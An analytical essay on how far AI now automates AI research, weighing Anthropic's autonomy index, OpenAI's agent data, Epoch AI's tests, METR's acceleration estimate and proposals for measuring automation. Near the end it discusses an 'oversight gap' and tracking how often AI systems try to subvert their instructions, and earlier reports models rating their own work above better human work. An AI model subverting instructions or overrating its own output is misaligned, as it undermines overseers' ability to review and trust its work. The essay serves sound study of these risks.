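Counting tasks can instead overstate how much work Claude has taken over. Since a task that Claude leads now takes only an hour, the team might ask for 15 more, perhaps extra charts or small repairs. Claude would then lead 80% of the tasks without having taken over any more of the work that people used to do. Weighting tasks by the time they would have taken by hand would avoid both problems, but someone would have to guess that time, as in the productivity surveys.

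None of these weights reflects how much depends on a task. Deciding to scale up a training recipe might take three people an afternoon, and adjusting a chart might take just as long, but the scaling decision may commit a large part of a company's computing power for weeks. Favaro and Clark estimate that setting directions makes up a single-digit percentage of research work, so Claude could lead 90% of the work by time or by count without yet making any decisions about direction.

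The sample may also over-represent tasks that leave a written record. A bug report and the messages about it are easy to find in the company's records, but an idea that two researchers settle on over lunch may never be written down. If people make many of the important choices in such conversations, the 15,000 tasks would include too few of those choices, and the index would probably overstate Claude's overall part in the work.

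### The February figure

The growth from under 1% in February to 26% is harder to check than the 26% itself. Epoch AI published its scale in June, and Anthropic drew its task list from July's records, so the February figure must have been reconstructed later.

The figure could be too low if older work left less evidence of what Claude did. If the records show a finished experiment but not the instructions that led to it, a careful rater might assume that a person directed the work closely.

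Earlier statements from Anthropic's staff suggest that they had already delegated more than 1% of the work to Claude. In the August 2025 survey, some respondents said they could "fully delegate" more than 20% of their work, and by January 2026 the head of Claude Code had stopped editing code by hand. Fully delegated work should count as at least AL4. The statements and the index could still both be accurate if Anthropic rated whole categories of task, because a few people who fully delegate wouldn't raise the level of a category in which most of their colleagues still directed Claude step by step.

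Using July's task list for February could also understate the growth. If Claude took over a task so completely in the spring that staff stopped mentioning it, the task would be missing from the July records.

The share of tasks that pass a threshold can jump even when the work changes gradually. For example, agents might typically need three corrections per task in February and two in August. If the rater counts a task as AI-led when it needs no more than two, many tasks would newly count as AI-led within a few months, though each had changed only a little. The rise from under 1% to 26% is still good evidence that Anthropic's staff were handing more work to Claude, but it doesn't mean Claude was doing 26 times as much research.

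The writer Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, extrapolated Anthropic's data and found that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and that nearly full automation was plausible by the end of that year. Todd says other methods give similar results.

The growth rate depends heavily on the February figure, which was reconstructed. If the share rose from 1% in February to 26% in August and continued in a straight line, Claude would lead half the work about six months after August. If the true February share was 10%, reaching half would take nine months. Growth could also speed up as models improve, or slow down if the tasks easiest to hand over went first.

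### Claude as the judge of Claude's work

Anthropic compared Claude's ratings with those of its staff. They matched exactly in 59% of cases and were within one level of each other in 97%. Pairs of staff gave matching ratings in only 35% of cases.

Claude agreed with people more than they agreed with one another, which could happen if Claude rated accurately and people made scattered mistakes. If Claude were always right and each person were right 59% of the time, two people would both be right in about 35% of cases (0.59 × 0.59), and would sometimes agree on a wrong level. But Claude could also match people fairly often by staying close to the most common answer.

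The 97% figure is weak evidence because most of the work is in the middle of the scale. In Anthropic's results, at least 64% of the work is at AL3 and none is at AL5. Someone who rated every task AL3 without reading about it would be within one level of the index's rating for more than 90% of the work.

The 26% depends on the line between AL3 and AL4, so misrating a task by one level there changes the result. Random errors wouldn't cancel out, because many more tasks lie below the line than above it. Suppose Claude truly led 15 out of 100 tasks, and another 75 were at AL3. If the rater mistakenly moved 15% of each group across the line, about 11 tasks would rise to AL4 and about two would fall to AL3. The measured share would be 24% instead of 15%.

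The February result is somewhat reassuring on this point. If much of the work was already at AL3 by then, a rater who overrated tasks that often would have put far more than 1% at AL4. But if most of the work was still at AL2, few tasks would have been close enough to AL4 for these errors to show.

A consistent bias would be harder to detect than random error. Suppose a researcher's instruction contained the entire idea for an experiment, but the copy of Claude that gathered the evidence summarised it as a general request. The copy that assigned the levels would then rate the task AL4, because the agent would appear to have worked from a high-level request. The two copies probably also share the same assumptions about what counts as leading, so one may not correct the other's mistakes.

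Asking staff doesn't fully solve this, because people who work with Claude can also overrate its part, as some did at first with Mythos Preview. METR's criticisms of the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report included the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers from such surveys. Two colleagues agree on a level only 35% of the time, so there may be no settled answer to compare Claude's with.

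Raters from outside the company, or models from another developer, would be a more independent check. Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations, give them access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams, and have them monitor measures such as the index. The public might still see little of what they find, as happened with METR's assessment, which was heavily redacted.

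The index seems reliable enough to show broadly that people direct or supervise almost all of Anthropic's research, that Claude takes a large part in most of it, and that staff leave a growing minority of tasks largely to Claude. The evidence is too imprecise to distinguish, say, 20% from 30%.

### What OpenAI's agents do

OpenAI hasn't published a percentage like Anthropic's. It announced an automated "research intern" in September 2026, but its definition of one is loose. Only some of the intern's tasks must be ones that would take a person days, and the definition sets no minimum success rate, so an agent could qualify even if it often failed or needed help with the longest tasks.

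OpenAI also released data on agent use in its research organisation. At the start of 2026, the median researcher used agents only modestly. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of computation a day, at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers. Willison (2026) chose the chart of this rise as the best illustration of how rapidly agent use had grown at the company.

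The researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 worth of AI a day, nearly twelve times the median, so the organisation's totals may reflect its heaviest users more than a typical researcher. "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organisation, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure.

OpenAI used Epoch AI's list of tasks to sort its agents' output, measured in tokens (short pieces of text that a model reads or writes). In January, most of the output was code for research and infrastructure. By August, output had grown in every category, notably in technical help and monitoring of training runs. High-level planning remained a minimal share of the total.

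This suggests that OpenAI's researchers use agents mainly to carry out research that people have planned. But token counts exaggerate the difference between execution and planning because, like lines of code, they measure how much is written rather than how much it matters. A decision to abandon a line of research might take one sentence, while the code to continue it might take thousands of tokens. Even if agents made half of all planning decisions, planning could still be a tiny share of their output.

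Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) looked at decisions instead of tokens and found a similar division. It analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it. Claude also did more work per instruction when the person knew the subject well. The study covers many occupations, so it can't establish how AI researchers in particular work, but it gives some reason to believe that OpenAI's pattern isn't just an effect of counting tokens.

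OpenAI also estimated how often its agents succeed. It used an AI classifier to judge the outcome of researchers' tasks from records and to estimate how long each task would have taken a person. From January to July, success rates generally rose at several levels of difficulty. But over the last six months, a person intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours.

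That figure leaves out failures, so agents finished an even smaller share of all such tasks alone. If agents succeeded at 60 of 100 such tasks, for example, they would have completed fewer than 30 without help. The data also leave out tasks whose outcome the classifier couldn't determine. Fixing a crash has a clear outcome, but exploring why a model behaves strangely may not, so the success rates probably describe engineering better than open-ended research.

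OpenAI's figure counts every intervention the same, whether it is a single sentence or a complete change of plan. Under Epoch AI's definitions, an agent that needed one correction could still have led the task. OpenAI's data are therefore compatible with Anthropic's index, but they don't show whether AI leads a similar share of the work at both companies.

### Why agent hours aren't human hours

OpenAI's most quoted figure is the running time of its research agents. Before June 2026, the agents ran for fewer total hours than the organisation's staff worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. Jungco (2026) notes in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* that this may sound as if AI provided three additional researchers per person.

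OpenAI counts eight hours as a workday, so 3.1 agent-workdays come to about 25 hours. A single agent running day and night would nearly reach that total. Researchers can also run several agents at once, and those agents can start others, so the hours add up quickly.

An hour of agent running time does not correspond to a fixed amount of human work. Suppose a researcher sets four agents to work on the same bug, each with a different theory of its cause. They run for two hours each, and she spends 40 minutes reading the results and keeps one fix. The agents ran for eight hours in total, but if she could have found the bug herself in three hours, they saved her two hours and 20 minutes.

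Monitoring can widen the gap between the hours an agent logs and the human work it replaces. An agent may log ten hours watching a training run overnight, when an engineer would otherwise have gone to bed and checked the run in the morning. That may be useful, because catching a fault at 2 a.m. saves hours of computing time, but it doesn't replace ten hours of anyone's work.

Running time can also understate an agent's contribution. If an agent takes ten minutes to write a program that would have taken a person eight hours, only ten minutes count towards its running time. Faster models would finish the same work in less time, so the ratio could fall while AI did more of the research.

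Wilmers and colleagues found six agent-hours for each hour an Anthropic employee worked, but this does not show that AI does twice as much at Anthropic as at OpenAI. Their figure covers interactive agents across a company that includes salespeople and lawyers, while OpenAI's covers its research organisation. The agents also run at different speeds on different tasks.

The rise in agents' running time at OpenAI is more informative than its level. It went from less than human working time to three times as much in a few months, which shows that researchers found many more uses for agents. Computing power is scarce at an AI company, so managers would presumably object if most of that use had no value. But to learn how much labour the agents replaced, OpenAI would need to know which tasks people would have done without them and how long those tasks would have taken.

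### Choosing the next step

AI has improved quickly at research that someone else has already designed. Anthropic reports that AI systems reproduced research results about 20% of the time on one benchmark in 2024 and reached the top of its scale fifteen months later. Choosing what to do next is harder to test, because there is usually no known right answer to check against.

Anthropic took moments from real research sessions when a person had chosen a next step, had a model propose its own, and compared the two. According to gentic.news, the best model's choice beat the person's 51% of the time in November 2025, with Claude Opus 4.5, and 64% of the time by April 2026, with Mythos Preview.

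Anthropic chose those 129 moments because the person had made a mistake, so the 64% figure does not show that Claude now has better research judgement than Anthropic's staff. On 127 other moments, where the person had chosen well, Claude's proposal was better only about 20% of the time.

How often Claude would improve on a researcher's decisions therefore depends on how often researchers go wrong. If a fraction *e* of their decisions are mistakes like those in the test, and the rest are as strong as the 127 good ones, Claude's choice would be better in a share of

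*S* = 0.64*e* + 0.20(1 − *e*)

If researchers make mistakes in 20% of their decisions, Claude beats them on about 29% of decisions. It would beat them on half only if they made mistakes in about 68%, which would be a very poor record for experts. These estimates are rough because many real decisions are neither clear mistakes nor especially good.

Claude's 20% score on strong choices is low partly because of how the test is designed. When a person has already picked an excellent next step, there may be nothing better to propose, and a model that suggested the same step wouldn't have beaten it. Claude's proposals in the other 80% of cases were therefore not necessarily bad.

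The sample is also small. If the 129 moments are independent, chance alone means the true figure behind the 64% could be anywhere from about 56% to 72%. The rise from 51% to 64% is probably a real improvement, since both models were tested on the same kind of moment, but the test can't show precisely how large it is.

A model that finds a better step in most cases where an expert went wrong would still be valuable as a second opinion. But researchers don't know at the time which of their decisions are mistakes. If they always followed Claude, they would improve on some bad choices but also replace some excellent ones with worse ones. They would gain most by asking Claude for alternatives and judging these themselves, so the work would still depend on human judgement.

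### A test on Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI has tested whether models can do its staff's jobs. In February 2026 its researcher Anson Ho tried to automate his work, and AI failed every task he gave it. Epoch AI then assembled a larger set of tasks that its staff do regularly, including planning research projects and designing graphics. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that the models must find the relevant background and use the right tools, and that Epoch AI judges them by the standards it applies to people.

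In October 2026 the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported a new round in November with six models. GPT-6.2 Astra also averaged 65%, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. None of the six met the standard for an employee on any task.

A model can score 82% and still complete nothing to that standard, because the average gives credit for partial success. For example, a report may have sound data and clear charts but a wrong main conclusion. How much labour a partly successful report saves depends on what is wrong with it. An editor could rewrite a clumsy paragraph in minutes, but if the model chose the wrong method, someone may have to start again.

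The models did best where the job was well defined. Two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as Epoch AI would expect a contractor to. On research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and struggle to identify the most important findings. These are weaknesses in judgement, an area where Anthropic's staff also thought Mythos Preview was weak.

GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 score about the same on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results but differ by 17 points on this work. Benchmark scores are evidently a poor guide to how much of a research job a model can do, which supports Epoch AI's case for looking at the tasks themselves.

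The test is limited evidence about AI companies. Epoch AI studies the AI industry and doesn't train leading models, so its work includes more writing and less engineering than Anthropic's. Its staff also judged how well AI could do their own jobs, and they may have been strict. Some AI companies have unreleased models that are stronger than the public ones, as the analyst Peter Wildeford points out in a post that Mowshowitz quotes. These companies can also run their models with far more computing power than outsiders can.

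Epoch AI's results don't contradict Anthropic's index. When Claude "leads" a task at Anthropic, a person may still correct its work and must approve it. In Epoch AI's test, the model's work had to meet the standard for an employee. Claude could therefore lead a quarter of a company's research and still fail every task in that test.

Hong also found that the models rated their own output above better work by people. This is a reason to want outside raters for Anthropic's index, but it doesn't show that Claude's ratings there are biased, because deciding who led a project is a different task from rating the quality of a report. The finding is a more direct obstacle to AL5, because a model working with nobody to check it would have to recognise when its own result wasn't good enough.

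## Whether AI development as a whole has sped up

A company can hand most of its coding and much of its research to AI without its models improving any faster. Its staff may spend the extra output on less important work, or each new advance may take more experiments than the last. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both tried to judge how fast their AI development as a whole is moving. Google DeepMind saw no significant speed-up by the autumn of 2026, while METR, in an outside evaluation, estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before.

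### What Amdahl's law allows

Amdahl's law gives the overall speed-up as

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

where AI makes a fraction *p* of the work *s* times as fast. Suppose coding fills half of a researcher's 40-hour week and AI makes it eight times as fast, so *p* is 0.5 and *s* is 8. The coding shrinks from 20 hours to two and a half, and everything else still takes 20. She finishes the week's work in 22.5 hours, which is about 1.8 times as fast. Doubling her coding speed again would raise that only to 1.9, because coding now fills just a ninth of her working time.

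| Part of the work accelerated | That part 8 times as fast | 100 times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.3 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 90% | 4.7 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 95% | 5.9 | 16.8 | 20 |

For AI development to become ten times as fast overall, AI would have to speed up more than 90% of the work. If it sped up 91%, that part would have to become about 100 times as fast, while at 95%, 19 times as fast would be enough. Once AI does most of the work, small differences in the share left to people therefore have a large effect on the overall speed.

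The law assumes that people do the same mix of work as before, but they rarely do when one kind of work gets much faster. If the researcher keeps coding for half the week, she writes eight times as much code and does as much of everything else as before. In the version of Kwa's model where code and other work substitute moderately well for each other, her output rises about 2.8-fold instead of 1.8-fold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, relays an example from METR's interviews at Anthropic. Before AI, people skipped some experiments because an idea took a day or two to code, and they now try far more ideas. The gain is smaller if they had been right to skip those experiments.

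The result also depends on whether *p* measures hours of work or days on the calendar. If AI takes over 90% of the staff's effort but training runs still take up half of the months needed to develop a model, the maximum speedup is tenfold in effort but twofold in calendar time. 凤凰网's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), a Chinese article sceptical of an "intelligence explosion", points out that one large training run takes months and that new chips and data centres take years. It also cites an Epoch AI calculation in which chip production, power grids and communication delays still hold back the overall pace even when algorithm design and coding become 1,000 times as fast. These limits are not completely fixed, because researchers can learn a lot from small, short experiments and a better algorithm can shorten the training run.

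### Google DeepMind's steady index

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report, found no significant end-to-end acceleration, though AI was already writing most of Google DeepMind's code when the laboratory published it. By September, 91.3% of the code changes submitted inside the laboratory were written mainly by AI, according to 凤凰网. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 75% Google announced in April, which covered new code across the whole company.

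Only 11.9% of merge requests (also called pull requests) were "fully autonomous", meaning that a person gave the AI fewer than three rounds of instructions. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026) reports that the other 88.1% still needed a human to steer or contribute.

Counting instructions is a crude way to measure autonomy. A change counts as autonomous if an engineer works out a complete design and sends it in one long message, even though she has done much of the thinking. It doesn't count if she sends a vague request and then replies "go on" twice. The 11.9% figure could therefore be too high or too low, and it isn't comparable with the 26% of research work that Anthropic says Claude leads.

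Decrypt also reports that Google DeepMind's internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the laboratory attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. This is the best evidence for the bottleneck reading from any AI company, because AI was writing a very high share of the code while progress continued at an ordinary rate. Google also had no obvious commercial reason to publicise this result.

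AI could have contributed a lot even if the rate of progress stayed steady. 凤凰网 cites research by the Stanford economist Charles Jones and others on Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. The industry had to expand its research effort more than 18-fold to maintain that pace. If AI research is getting harder in a similar way, Google DeepMind needs more research effort every year to keep its index rising at the same rate. AI might be supplying much of that effort, and without it the index might have risen more slowly.

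This possibility helps explain how Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google DeepMind's chief, could call recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, reports that Kavukcuoglu credited it for both the quality of the Gemini 4 models and the speed of their release, but did not claim that the process runs without people.

The release schedule is weak evidence of faster progress. Google released four Gemini 4 variants between October 13 and November 18, each with a different trade-off between speed and depth. A company can release several related models in five weeks without its best model improving any faster than before.

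The claim about quality is harder to reconcile with the October report. The two don't strictly contradict each other, because three of the four models came out after Argon and the laboratory's figures for code changes stop in September. Google could largely settle the question by republishing its index with the later models included. Until it does, the measured trend deserves more weight than the interview remark.

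### Anthropic's estimate of just under two

In a public risk report in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had significantly sped up its research, though "not yet by a factor of 2". The company uses the report to judge whether its models have become dangerous. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) adds that Anthropic was less confident in this judgement than before. Its most concrete tests had begun to "saturate", meaning they no longer registered improvements in the models.

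The private version of the report conveyed more doubt. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. But it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR read the private version and calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". This criticism is fair, because someone who read only the public sentence could reasonably have imagined a factor of 1.3.

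A doubling in the rate of progress matters because Anthropic's safety policy attaches consequences to it. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, lists the policy's two conditions for "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research, and AI must plausibly be the cause, rather than computing power or some other input. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its assessment, thinks Anthropic has already met both conditions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, is more cautious. It agrees that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

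Anthropic's August statement compares research with AI to the same research without it, while its policy compares today's progress with that of an earlier period. If advances are getting harder to find, a company could work twice as fast as it would without AI and still progress no faster than it did two years ago. Google DeepMind may be in roughly this position, with a large uplift from AI but a flat rate of progress.

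### Why four times can mean less than two

In March, Anthropic's research staff estimated that AI had roughly quadrupled their output, but the company estimated that overall progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. These estimates can both be true because staff output is only one of the things that make models better.

Cotra works backwards from a doubling of progress. Suppose that a fraction *a* of progress normally comes from research and the rest from larger training runs, which keep growing at their usual pace. To double the total, research must produce its advances

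*r* = 1 + 1/*a*

times as fast. If research accounts for two thirds of progress, *r* is 2.5, and if it accounts for half, *r* is 3. Cotra then assumes that researchers' labour and the computing power for experiments matter about equally. In that case, labour alone must speed up by the square of *r*, or roughly six to nine times. Allowing for uncertainty about the first step, Cotra gives a range of four to nine.

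Cotra also accounts for diminishing returns. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so researchers need more and more help to maintain the new pace. Cotra thinks that after several months at double speed, they might need an uplift of about tenfold to keep it up.

| Estimate | Labour speed-up needed to double AI progress |
|---|---|
| Cotra | 4 to 9 at first, perhaps 10 after some months |
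| Redwood Research | About 5.3 |
| AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, as Redwood Research reads its model | About 8 |
| Anthropic | About 40, or ten times the fourfold estimate |

By almost all of these estimates, a fourfold speed-up is too small to double the pace of AI development. The poll is therefore consistent with the company's judgement even if every respondent was right, and more easily so if they overstated their gains. Anthropic's figure of 40 is an outlier, and may reflect doubts about the poll more than a belief that labour matters so little.

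The two figures also cover different periods. A poll about Mythos Preview measures how much that model helps staff build later ones, but staff built Mythos Preview itself with help from weaker models. Anthropic cited this delay as a reason for reassurance, arguing that if AI had helped push Mythos Preview above the trend, earlier models were responsible rather than the one under assessment. Redwood Research thinks the opposite follows, because if weaker models already caused a large acceleration, stronger ones should cause a larger one.

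### METR's comparison with the earlier trend

METR began its assessment of Anthropic in August, when the company's public position was still "not yet by a factor of 2". Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes eleven weeks of work by the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. METR's published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score.

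METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025. It was able to include models that Anthropic never released, and to date them from when most employees gained access. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did from March 2024 until then. Mowshowitz writes that outsiders could previously explain the data from public models as a single jump with Mythos Preview, followed by progress at the usual speed. The data from unreleased models make a lasting speedup more likely.

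The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR varied its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests two possible reasons for the lower figure: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

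The choice of starting point can change such a comparison a lot. Anthropic reports that the length of the software tasks AI can reliably complete now doubles about every four months instead of every seven, which would be 1.75 times the old rate. But growth slowed across the three Claude models it gives as examples. Claude Opus 3 could do four-minute tasks in March 2024, Claude Sonnet 3.7 could do tasks of an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 could do 12-hour tasks a year after that. That is about four and a half doublings in the first year and three in the second. These examples don't refute the trend, which is based on many more models, but they show how easily a weak early model can distort a comparison over time.

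AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year before. Most of the METR team also judged that a doubling was likely, but their conclusion is narrower. It covers capabilities on well-specified tasks, where someone can state the goal and grade the answer, and it is unclear how far the gains extend to open-ended work. The team would not have been surprised if the true speedup were near 1.3x or 3x.

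Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, is suspicious of METR's assessment. He says METR has close ties to the industry, calls the assessment "commissioned by Anthropic", and notes that it appeared shortly before the company's shares went on sale. METR took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny, though Anthropic let it use its models for free. The redactions are the more serious problem, because outsiders cannot check whether the hidden evidence strengthens the public part.

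The result surprised some well-informed people. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 that year. Anthropic's system cards had given estimates of at least 1.5 and about 1.7. It now seems more likely than not that development at Anthropic has sped up, but the public evidence doesn't show whether the increase is modest or a doubling.

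### Computing power as a rival cause

A faster trend doesn't show that AI caused the acceleration. METR estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. It also thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

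If scores rise 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase in speed, AI alone would have sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7. METR's "about twice" and Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2" are therefore closer than they seem. By Redwood Research's formula, a factor of 1.7 requires staff to work about 3.8 times as fast, which is close to the fourfold estimate from March but far below the twelvefold average from Anthropic's October polls, in which staff voted with emoji reactions on Slack. Cotra notes that the poll average is consistent with the tenfold uplift her calculation suggests. But METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and agreement between two numbers this uncertain adds little support to either.

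Computing power is the most obvious alternative explanation. A company can use more of it to train the final model or to run more experiments while deciding how to train it. In either case, computing power would have to grow faster than usual to explain an acceleration, because the earlier trend already includes the effect of its usual growth.

Lorica reports that METR is confident the training runs are not the explanation. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave figures that support this view in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026). Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and public estimates have typically been too high. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms. Outsiders who overestimate the computing power used to train a model will attribute to hardware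 some of the progress that came from research.

Kaplan also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so his figures don't settle the second possibility. Better algorithms come from experiments, which need processors. OpenAI warned of this in its own data, saying that its researchers were running more experiments partly because the company had more computing power. If a laboratory doubles its computing power, each researcher can run twice as many experiments of the same size without any help from agents.

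Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses this to dispute METR's 80% figure. Researchers who get through ideas faster need more processors to test them, so Anthropic would have had a strong incentive to expand its computing power for research as AI's help increased. After accounting for that expansion, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below half.

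A simple case shows how this can happen. Tadepalli borrows Redwood Research's model, in which research speed is proportional to

*L*^0.55 × *C*^0.45

where *L* is labour and *C* is the computing power for experiments. Suppose AI makes the staff 2.5 times as fast and the company also gives them 2.5 times the computing power they would otherwise have had. Research then goes 2.5 times as fast, a gain of 150%. With AI but no extra computing power, the gain would have been only about 66%, or less than half of the total.

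Extra processors without AI would have raised the speed by about 51%, which is only part of the remaining gain. The other 33 percentage points or so, a little over a fifth of the total gain, appear only when the company has both AI and the extra processors. If Anthropic bought the processors because AI had made them more useful, one could also say that AI caused the whole increase. Tadepalli's argument depends on Anthropic's incentives, and the company hasn't published how its computing power for research grew.

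How much of the acceleration came from computing power rather than labour matters for policy. Tadepalli concludes that regulators who want to slow AI development should consider limiting the computing power used for research. Such limits would have less effect if labour alone drove the acceleration, although researchers with tens of times as many ideas would still need computing power to test them.

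### Proposals for measuring automation directly

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose more than a dozen measures of AI's role in research and its effects. They argue that existing data come mainly from benchmarks, which focus on software engineering and reveal little about choosing research ideas. They also want data on the consequences of automation, such as how often human reviewers miss AI's mistakes.

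Several of the measures would use records that companies already keep, such as researcher headcount, the distribution of computing power, and the capital share. The capital share here means the part of research spending that goes on things like computing rather than on people. It should rise if AI replaces researchers' labour, but it would also rise if processors became more expensive, so it could be misleading on its own. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that no single measure tracks automation perfectly and recommend using them in combination.

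They consider it somewhat harder to record how researchers divide their time, and suggest that outside organisations build time-tracking software to do so. Such data would supply the *p* in Amdahl's law. If coding fell from half of researchers' hours to a tenth, while checking AI's work rose from a tenth to a half, the company would know that its bottleneck had moved from coding to checking. They also list staff surveys and randomised comparisons of people with and without AI, though the comparisons require much more effort.

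Companies could also measure their control over AI development by recording which high-stakes decisions they let AI influence, what permissions AI systems have, and how often those systems try to subvert their instructions. Chan and colleagues define an "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Faster research could widen this gap by producing more code and experiments to review, though AI tools could also help review them. A rise in both high-stakes use and defects in AI's work would be a clear warning, even if the overall pace of progress had not changed.

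They also want companies to measure safety research separately from capabilities research. An average could conceal a large difference between the two, because it is easier to measure whether a model solves more problems than whether it hides misbehaviour.

Commercial secrecy limits what companies will publish, as Anthropic's redactions of METR's assessment show. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting and perhaps release only industry totals. Computing power is one of the measures they consider suitable, and they think companies could track it relatively easily. Quarterly figures for how much computing power Anthropic uses for experiments, for training and for running its own agents would do much to settle the dispute between METR and Tadepalli.
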